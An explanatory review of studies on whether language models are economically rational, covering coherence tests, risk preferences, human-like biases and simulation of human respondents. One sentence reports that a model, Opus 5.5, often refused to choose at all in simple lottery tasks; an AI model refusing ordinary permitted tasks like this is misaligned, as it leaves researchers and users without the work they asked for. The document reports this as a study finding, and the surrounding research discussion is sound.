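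Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at different prices. There were four sets of 25 tasks, and the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set 100 times and gave the same tasks to people from a representative US sample. To check that the test was hard enough, they also simulated people who chose at random, and 99.9% of them violated GARP.

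| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo** | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo, prices reworded** | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo, choice of 11 bundles** | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The model scored higher than people on the original tasks. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the budgets were the same. People also became less consistent, but their drop was smaller. The model's near-perfect scores therefore seem to depend on a familiar format, and they are weak evidence that it had stable preferences.

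Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families follow the four axioms of expected utility theory:

- **Completeness:** The model can compare any two options. The researchers asked, for example, whether it preferred $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options. Changing the answer counted as a violation.
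- **Transitivity:** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One set of questions compared a lie that saves a life with telling the truth or staying silent when either would lead to a death.
- **Continuity:** The model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, its choice should have switched only once.
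- **Independence:** Mixing the same third outcome into both options doesn't change which is better. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if it gets $10 otherwise in both cases.

In every family tested, models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that didn't. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximize their money. This gave each question a right answer, so a model could pass with arithmetic alone. The tests of completeness and transitivity are better evidence about preferences, because many of their questions set no goal.

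The same term can also mean different things in different studies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines "completeness" as the probability that the model's next token is one of the offered options. A model could score 100% on this measure and still change its answer whenever the options swap places, so we can't compare these scores with the completeness rate that Tak and colleagues measured.

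Post-training may also affect consistency. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports tests of ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles. Most chose transitively, and the only failures came from models trained to chat or follow instructions.

A model with coherent probabilities and consistent preferences might still not use those probabilities when it chooses. Economists have a test for this too, based on how someone divides money between investments that pay off in different circumstances. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have published results of this test for language models.

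### Scores that mix norms

Some benchmarks combine many tests into a broad assessment of rationality. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) cover psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behavior. They tested models including GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5, Llama 2 and several sizes of Qwen, and compared the models' scores with results from earlier studies of people.

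The benchmark includes questions with right answers, but also questionnaires in which the model describes itself. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, but how a model describes itself could be quite different from how it decides. The economics tests also cover attitudes to risk, although disliking gambling isn't a mistake.

The game theory tests do have an explicit norm, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The researchers had copies of each model play one another and measured how close their moves came to this equilibrium. Google's text-bison scored 0.78 and was the only model to beat people overall, who scored 0.72. The smallest model, ChatGLM2-6B, scored 0.36.

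But playing the equilibrium strategy doesn't always win. In the usual version of one of these games, the "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If the average is 30, the target is 20, and a player who picked 0 will probably lose. A benchmark that rewards closeness to equilibrium would still give that player the top score.

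The benchmark also scores cooperation differently depending on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate, cooperating lowers a model's score. When the game repeats indefinitely, cooperating raises its group score. Both scoring rules are defensible in game theory, but a single overall score would hide the difference. An evaluator who needs a model to negotiate contracts should use the scores for relevant games rather than the total.

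### Coherent but wrong

The most serious objection to coherence scores is that a coherent model can have false beliefs or terrible aims. In an example from *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016), someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does is coherent, but someone who is 99.9% sure that it does and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent. The second person's probabilities add up to 100.9%.

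On Andrews's scale, the first person scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.0045. But for the claim that HIV causes AIDS, the first person's Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible, and the second's is 0.000001. A belief like the first person's had severe consequences in South Africa, where researchers estimate that about 330,000 people died because the government failed to provide timely treatment.

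There is also some evidence that people whose estimates are coherent don't necessarily know more. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, mostly economists, about the accuracy of a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between how well a person's estimates fit together under Bayes' rule and how close those estimates were to the medical evidence. This was a small study of one topic, and it contrasts with the results on forecasting models. The most likely explanation is that someone who remembers the wrong statistics can still combine them correctly.

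Coherence also doesn't determine a model's goals. In the sharing task, Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave its own payment a weight of 0.51 and a stranger's 0.49, while people gave their own 0.74. The CCEI doesn't measure which weighting is better, and a completely selfish model could also score 1. Andrews says his scores should supplement other ways of evaluating and training models. He cites research by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had troubling goals. Later tests, however, have found considerable incoherence in models' values.

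Sensible behavior can also look inconsistent. In an example that Arkes and colleagues adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. This violates the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between the existing ones, because adding a second apple would change the guest's choice from "nothing" to "an apple".

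The inconsistency disappears if we describe the choice as "taking the last apple", which is a different act from taking one of two. But if we can redescribe options freely, any choice can be made to look consistent. An evaluator should therefore decide before the test which differences between situations matter. Otherwise, a model could fail just for being polite, or an erratic model could pass because its choices were redescribed afterward.

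### Does incoherence cost anything?

The lack of evidence that incoherence costs people money, described earlier, may not carry over to machines. In a preference reversal, someone may choose gamble A over gamble B but demand a higher price to sell B. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, but only four tested whether these cost people money.

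In these four studies, a trader exploited the inconsistency, and people generally learned to avoid it or lost less from it. In one study, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, all but 2 of 54 people stopped making reversals after three rounds.

A machine may not learn in the same way. Most deployed models don't update their weights after a conversation, so unless the system has memory, someone who finds a profitable inconsistency can use it again in the next conversation. That person can also search for inconsistencies by asking the model thousands of questions, more than most people would be willing to answer. Andrews cites work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showing that bettors and traders can exploit incoherent probabilities and circular preferences in language models.

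Prices collected by Tak and colleagues show how this could happen. They asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B for the most it would pay for small items such as mugs and notebooks, and the least it would accept to sell them. On average, it would pay $7.89 and accept $5.17. If it acted on those answers, someone could sell it an item, buy the item back and make $2.72 each time. The researchers asked only for prices and made no trades, but a company that let such a model buy and sell on its behalf would risk losing money this way.

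Philosophers disagree about whether the threat of exploitation proves that rationality requires every axiom of expected utility theory. Gustafsson (2022) argues that it can justify all of them. A common objection is that an agent with circular preferences could foresee the series of trades and refuse the first one. Gustafsson answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that other series of trades can exploit even agents with foresight.

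However, *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the theorem linking the axioms to expected utility doesn't involve exploitation. De Finetti's theorem does concern guaranteed losses, but it covers only betting at stated probabilities. For other choices, we need a separate argument that breaking an axiom leads to a loss. A trading program with incoherent preferences could still avoid the loss on mugs by following a simple rule, such as never selling an item for less than it paid.

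The evidence on people doesn't show that incoherence is harmless in machines. The danger depends on what the machine is allowed to do, and is greatest for a model that can spend money and deals with strangers. A model that only gives advice can't lose money in this way, but its inconsistency can still hurt people. If it recommends a loan for one applicant and rejects another with the same finances because the application was worded differently, it has treated at least one of them badly.

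### When no human answer can serve as the key

When evaluators don't know the right answer, they often score a model against expert answers instead. This works only while the experts are better than the model. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that a new drug will win approval, but the best human forecasters say 60%. A model that gives 80% will be marked 20 points off, while one that copies the forecasters will get a perfect score. As models improve, this method will increasingly penalize them for answers that are more accurate than the experts'.

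Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof that no person could have written. Long-range forecasts still have it, so Paleka and colleagues designed checks that let evaluators compare models without waiting for the outcomes or deciding which human forecasters to trust. They created 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028.

A coherence test can show that even a superhuman forecaster has made a mistake. If a model gives a 70% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 2030 and a 60% chance that they will sign it by 2035, at least one forecast must be wrong. We can see this without knowing anything about the countries. But the test doesn't identify which forecast is wrong, and a model that gave 60% for 2030 and 70% for 2035 would pass even though both forecasts could be badly mistaken.

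Passing is stronger evidence when the model is tested on many different rules. A model that always answers 50% passes the checks on negation and rewording, but it fails the check on conditional probability, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Developers could still train a model to pass all the published checks without improving its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to search for new questions on which the first is likely to give inconsistent answers, and Andrews makes a similar proposal.

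Evaluators can also score the same model on events that will be decided within a few weeks. If its more coherent forecasts are also more accurate, evaluators have some reason to treat coherence as a sign of accuracy on questions about the next decade. But the link might not hold over longer periods or for stronger models. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small group of forecasters, all based on models from 2024.

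## Do current models answer like people or like the textbook?

GPT-3 made several of the errors that people make, but many of these had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT by 2023, as Kraishan recounts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Researchers have since tested many more models. Some studies measure how well a model predicts people's choices, and others record the model's own choices. The results can differ, because a model could correctly predict that most people answer 80% in the taxi problem and still answer 41% itself.

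### Predicting people in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues took 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining:** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value every round.
- **Persuasion:** Over 20 rounds, a seller describes products of high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to work out when to trust the description.
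- **Negotiation:** A buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to deal with somebody else.
- **Matrix games:** Two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, or of a game in which they want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each option. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices won. The researchers ran the same comparison on one-round matrix games and on choices between two lotteries.

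| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Each task has fewer than 120 results because the researchers excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people well, or in which either model put too little probability on valid answers.

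The base models' advantage in repeated games was also large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, though only 0.11 in matrix games. The advantage didn't depend on the prompt's format, since base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same plain text or the same chat format. When the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do, the post-trained models still won only 3 of 108 comparisons.

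The reversal on simple tasks also appears within the repeated games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onward. Negotiation and persuasion followed the same pattern.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models expect the behavior people approve of. Raters reward cooperative and fair replies, but people who have played several rounds with someone may bluff or retaliate. Players can't retaliate in a single round, and people's choices in the one-shot games were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium (a correlation of 0.62). The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were (an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28).

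This explanation fits the results, but so does a simpler one. Textbooks discuss one-shot games so often that post-trained models may reproduce the standard answers. The participants also played against language models, mostly without knowing it, and these opponents may have behaved oddly. The 235 comparisons are not independent, because 97 involve Qwen models. However, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

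### A test across psychology

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, Psych-201, has about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, on subjects from gambling and moral dilemmas to recognizing English words. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on the responses of participants they had set aside, and scored each model by log loss.

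Post-training made the match with human behavior worse in every domain, but the average effects were small. Cohen's *d* was 0.07 for models trained to handle images, 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from a base model would be higher than one from a reasoning model about 54% of the time. The effect was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human reasoning shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

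The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average *d* was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Qwen's base models improved over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if the post-trained models didn't get worse at predicting people.

### Why do the studies disagree about simple tasks?

Psych-201 includes lotteries and economic games, so its results seem to conflict with the wins that post-trained models had on such tasks. Part of the explanation may be the scores, because overconfidence hurts log loss much more than correlation. Suppose two models predict how many people will choose option A in three lotteries:

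| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Correlation with people | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| **Post-trained model** | 1% | 50% | 99% | 1.0 | 1.16 |
| **Base model** | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The post-trained model wins on correlation and the base model wins on log loss, where lower is better.

But overconfidence can't explain all of the Psych-201 results. Binz and colleagues also counted how often people chose the option to which a model gave the highest probability. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower this score, but post-trained models did worse on it too.

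The more likely explanation is that the models had different information. In Psych-201, a model is given everything a participant did earlier in the session, so even a simple lottery may follow dozens of choices by the same person. In the lotteries and one-shot games used by Shapira and colleagues, the model was given only the current problem. If base models are better at learning a person's habits, they should do better whenever there is a history to learn from, as they did in the repeated games from the second round onward.

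Both studies include the same collection of one-shot games, so researchers could test this directly. They could score the same models on those games using both measures, with and without each participant's earlier choices.

### Beliefs and preferences

Other studies look at the choices that models make themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how to use a base rate, and six concerned preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses. One of the preference questions has two parts:

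- You receive $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000?
- You receive $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

Both parts offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory because only the wording has changed.

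The largest models in the study were mostly rational about beliefs, but often resembled people on preferences:

| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and Claude 2 was mostly human-like on only one preference question.

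The split is imperfect. Bini and colleagues showed the models a chart of past values and asked for forecasts. The larger models judged fairly accurately how long a rise or fall would persist when forecasting one step ahead, but, like people, they expected it to persist too long when forecasting five steps ahead. All 12 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Is risk aversion an error?

Answers to belief questions can usually be checked against a fact or a theorem, but for preferences, expected utility theory requires only that people be consistent, whatever level of risk they accept. Bini and colleagues follow this principle in part. They count a model as rational if it takes the certain option in both versions of the question above, and as human-like if it switches. If a model gambles both times, they classify its answer as "other", even though it is just as consistent.

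Some benchmarks count caution as a bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and reported biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time. One of its examples offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the paper classifies taking the 100 coins as biased.

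Whether it is a mistake depends on how much the player has. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of total wealth, so that each extra coin matters less to someone who is richer:

| Coins at the start | Utility of the certain 100 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ln 160 = 5.08 | 0.8 ln 260 + 0.2 ln 10 = 4.91 | Take the 100 coins |
| 1,000 | ln 1,100 = 7.00 | 0.8 ln 1,200 + 0.2 ln 950 = 7.04 | Gamble |

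Both players are perfectly rational and have the same attitude to risk. The risk of ruin is a weaker reason to refuse a bet when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth. Someone with $10,000 in the bank can't easily use that risk to justify refusing a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5.

In another example from Knipper and colleagues, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants. The benchmark counts it as biased to guess that the person in dress pants is the therapist. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, Bayes' rule supports that guess. The overall bias rates therefore probably count some sensible answers as biased.

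Newer models have moved toward maximizing the average payoff. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, which they varied to find where each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, well below the gamble's average value of 10. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The researchers count 9.5 as fully risk neutral, presumably because the certain amounts were whole numbers and a neutral model switches between 9 and 10.

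Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its switching point moved by as much as 1.5 tokens when the researchers changed how they presented the options. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2. (Higher numbers on Mikaelson and colleagues' measures mean less stability, although they describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four.) Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose at all.

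Maximizing the average is only one of the policies that expected utility theory allows, and it can suit a user badly, so the risk-neutral models are not necessarily more rational than the others. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat each problem as pure arithmetic, even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints.

A model's choices between lotteries may not predict its advice well. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and 547 people using risk questionnaires, choices between lotteries, and real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. Models that described themselves as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice, but their lottery choices didn't predict their advice. Likewise, people's questionnaire answers predicted which advice they preferred, but their lottery choices did not. Someone choosing a model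 for career advice would therefore learn more from its questionnaire answers than from its lottery choices.

### Good choices, unfamiliar learning

A model can also reach good decisions in ways that people don't. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

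In the first task, players drew cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run because of large penalties, and the other two paid less but were better overall. All five models scored higher than people. By the last ten rounds, both models and people mostly chose the good decks. People divided their choices about equally between the two, while each model favored one, although both decks had the same average payoff. Some models preferred the deck with frequent small penalties, and others preferred the one with rare larger penalties.

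In the second task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players guessed that box's color and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four, and more when the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% at every ratio.

Li and colleagues call those two models close to optimal on this task because always betting 95% on the more common color gives the highest expected score. With a six-to-four split, each of these bets raises the expected score by 19%. But a player who starts with 100 points, wins one bet and loses the next ends with 100 × 1.95 × 0.05 = 9.75 points. The high average comes from a few players who keep winning, while most players lose nearly everything. People's smaller bets are a reasonable way to avoid this, and calling them suboptimal assumes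 that only the average matters.

In the third task, players had to match cards by color, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changed without warning. Four of the five models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people. The errors those four models made were mostly from sticking to the old rule after it changed, while people made more errors that followed no rule.

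It is harder to compare how the models and people learned than to compare their scores. In every round, the models received a list of their earlier choices and results, while people saw each result on a screen as they played. This written record may explain some of the models' faster learning, but it doesn't explain why two models bet almost everything on a six-to-four chance. The human participants were students in Xi'an with an average age of 19, which may also limit the comparison.

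### Biases in newer models

Studies from late 2026 have found model errors that differ from the usual human ones. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3. The seven models showed strong anchoring, meaning that an irrelevant number pulled their estimates toward it, as it does with people. But on four of the other five biases, all seven leaned in the opposite direction from people. With just five questions per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, where the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss.

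A reversed bias is useless both as advice and as a prediction of what people would do, as was GPT-3's answer about the black cab.

Extra reasoning didn't reduce these biases, but the models did little of it. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning per question, and at that setting Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118. We can't tell from this experiment whether much longer reasoning would help.

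Models may also answer well when they have all the evidence but go wrong when they have to find it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models to look up facts about fictional people. The first page of search results contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. They changed only the order of the documents. When the misleading document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer 45.5 percentage points more often, and Claude Opus 5 did so 26 points more often. When they put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they found no clear effect of order in nine of the ten models.

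The two models went wrong for different reasons. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document and in 43% of the 142 trials in which it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the correct document but still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. Telling a model to read more might therefore help Opus 5 but probably not GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model could make only three searches or document openings in total, so a higher limit might also reduce the effect. Xiao and Yu had no human comparison group, so their results show a bias but not whether it matches a human one.

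### Where do the biases come from?

The simplest explanation is that models copy the choices that their training text describes. This seems to account for much of what base models do, but post-training then changes those patterns. Shapira and colleagues describe this change with a standard formula for training on human ratings:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

Here *r* is the reward for a response, and *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose one player has just betrayed another, and the base model gives a 40% chance that the victim will retaliate and 60% that the victim will cooperate. If the reward for cooperating is higher by 2*β*, its weight becomes 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43, while retaliation keeps a weight of 0.4. The chance of retaliation falls from 40% to about 8%. Raters can produce this shift just by preferring the cooperative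 response, without claiming that people rarely retaliate.

Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings also explain why larger models have human-like preferences. But they didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so this is a conjecture. The Psych-201 results count somewhat against it, because post-training made models worse at predicting what people do, including in risky choices.

Some model biases are unlikely to come from copying human writing. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) cite studies in which models preferred text written by language models to text written by people, and developed biases about newly invented social groups. They also argue that post-training can hide a bias without removing it. In one study they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned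 lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English when dialect was the only clue to race.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. They give evidence of this for some social biases, but it isn't true of every classic reasoning error, since recent models rarely break the conjunction rule.

Models may also learn biases from research that warns against them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this idea in experiments on two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

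The researchers first invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, then asked whether the models themselves preferred a guaranteed payment or a lottery that paid 10 coins in one currency or the other. When the guaranteed payment was also 10 coins, in 37.5% of runs the model took it only if it was in Tenits. When it was 5 coins, half what the lottery paid, the model still did so in 17% of runs.

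Following the crowd may be reasonable, because people might have a good reason to prefer Tenits. So in the next experiment, the researchers told the models that people prefer *12* Tenits to *11* Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose the 12 Tenits, so this choice is no evidence that people like Tenits better. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before.

The next experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The researchers described a fictional study in which people either avoided losses or took risks to make gains, then offered the models coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. They estimated how many times more a loss mattered to each model than a gain of the same size:

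| What the fictional study found | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid losses (10,583 participants) | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| People avoid losses (43 participants) | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| People seek gains (10,583 participants) | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| People seek gains (43 participants) | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The models copied the people in the study almost as much when there were 43 participants as when there were 10,583, although a careful reader would give much less weight to the smaller group.

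Finally, the researchers gave the models real papers about loss aversion, either summarized or in full. Without a paper, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times as much weight as gains. That figure rose to 1.79 with a summary of a paper that reported 1.96 for people, and to 1.52 with the full paper. A paper that found almost no loss aversion lowered it to 1.04 with the summary and 1.08 with the full text. Qwen2.5 was given only the summaries, and its figures moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

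Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, even when they describe the behavior as a bias. The design of this last experiment weakens that conclusion, because the prompt told the models to use *only* the information provided, which could reasonably be read as an instruction to answer as the people in the paper would. In the currency experiments, the researchers asked for the model's own preferences, so the results are better evidence of copying, but the prompts didn't describe anyone's choice as a mistake.

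In a test that avoids this problem, Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors, gave them a summary of the research on how people misjudge gains and losses, and told them to avoid these mistakes. Rational answers to three questions on the subject fell by about 29%, and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Telling the models to be rational investors without the summary had slightly increased rational answers to preference questions, so the summary seems to have caused the drop.

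In all of these experiments, the researchers put the text in the prompt, where a model may treat it as a hint about what the user wants. To find out whether the same papers have this effect as training data, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the research on biases and one without it, and compare their choices.

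## When should a model reproduce human errors?

Human errors are worth copying when a model's task is to predict people or to stand in for them, because a stand-in that behaves more sensibly than the people it represents gives false information about them. A model that gives too much weight to losses, as people do, could help an economist predict how people will react to a new tax, even though it is a poor financial adviser.

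### If the stand-in is too sensible

Suppose a government wants to know whether more workers would save for retirement if employers enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Fully rational workers would make the same decision either way, since opting in and opting out each take one short form. A simulation of such workers would suggest that automatic enrollment makes no difference. Real people tend to stick with the default, so the simulation would miss the main reason for the policy.

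A model that simulates respondents in a trial run of a survey should reproduce human errors. Real respondents skim, misread double negatives and lose interest partway through. Simulated respondents who read every question carefully can't show which questions need rewriting.

Binz and colleagues suggest using simulated patients to train psychiatrists and simulated students to design lessons. A simulated patient who lists every symptom in order and never skips a dose gives a trainee no practice in finding out what real patients leave out. Many children add 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gives 2/5. A simulated student who always answers 5/6 doesn't help a teacher test an explanation of why 2/5 is wrong. Random wrong answers wouldn't help either, because the teacher needs a student who makes this particular mistake and stops making it after a good explanation.

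People also need realistic opponents to practice against. Someone preparing to negotiate a salary should face a manager who bluffs, gets annoyed and sometimes rejects a reasonable offer. Companies that test customer service software on simulated customers need realism too, because software that does well with customers who calmly give their order number may fail with angry customers who have lost it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, argue that training models to be helpful makes them too agreeable and too alike to play customers well.

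Simulated people who act rationally are still useful for comparison. An economist who wants to know how much human error costs a market has to simulate the market without it.

### Models expect people to be rational

Asking a model to predict what people will do doesn't guarantee a realistic prediction. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had five models predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

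When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a simple rule of picking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. GPT-4o mostly predicted that people would follow the rule. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

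Leaving out the step-by-step reasoning made the predictions less rational, but also less correlated with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, seems to have ignored the probabilities completely in some problems.

In a second experiment, the models saw which objects a person had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. People also assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. An overly rational simulation therefore behaves as we expect other people to, which makes it hard to spot by reading it, so we have to compare it with records of what people did.

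### SimBench and later tests

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, made this comparison on a large scale. They combined 20 datasets of opinions, gambles, moral dilemmas and other questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score compares its total variation distance from the real answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

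score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform guess))

If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, the uniform guess is 0.2 away from them. A model that predicts a 60/40 split is 0.1 away and scores 50. A model that predicts that everyone will choose A is 0.3 away and scores −50, so it does worse than a model that knows nothing. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

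Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All 45 models are now old, but the pattern of their mistakes is still informative.

The models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also reports higher scores for attitudes than for behavior. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about conspiracy theories and willingness to manipulate others. If a health agency tested a vaccine campaign on such a simulated public, the simulation would include too few of the people the agency most needed to persuade.

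More reasoning didn't help much. A 4,000-token reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5, while higher reasoning effort raised o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the predictions too rational, which fits the results on gambles. But across eight models, these scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. A model can evidently predict the answers of people who know less than it does, and knowing more about the world probably helps.

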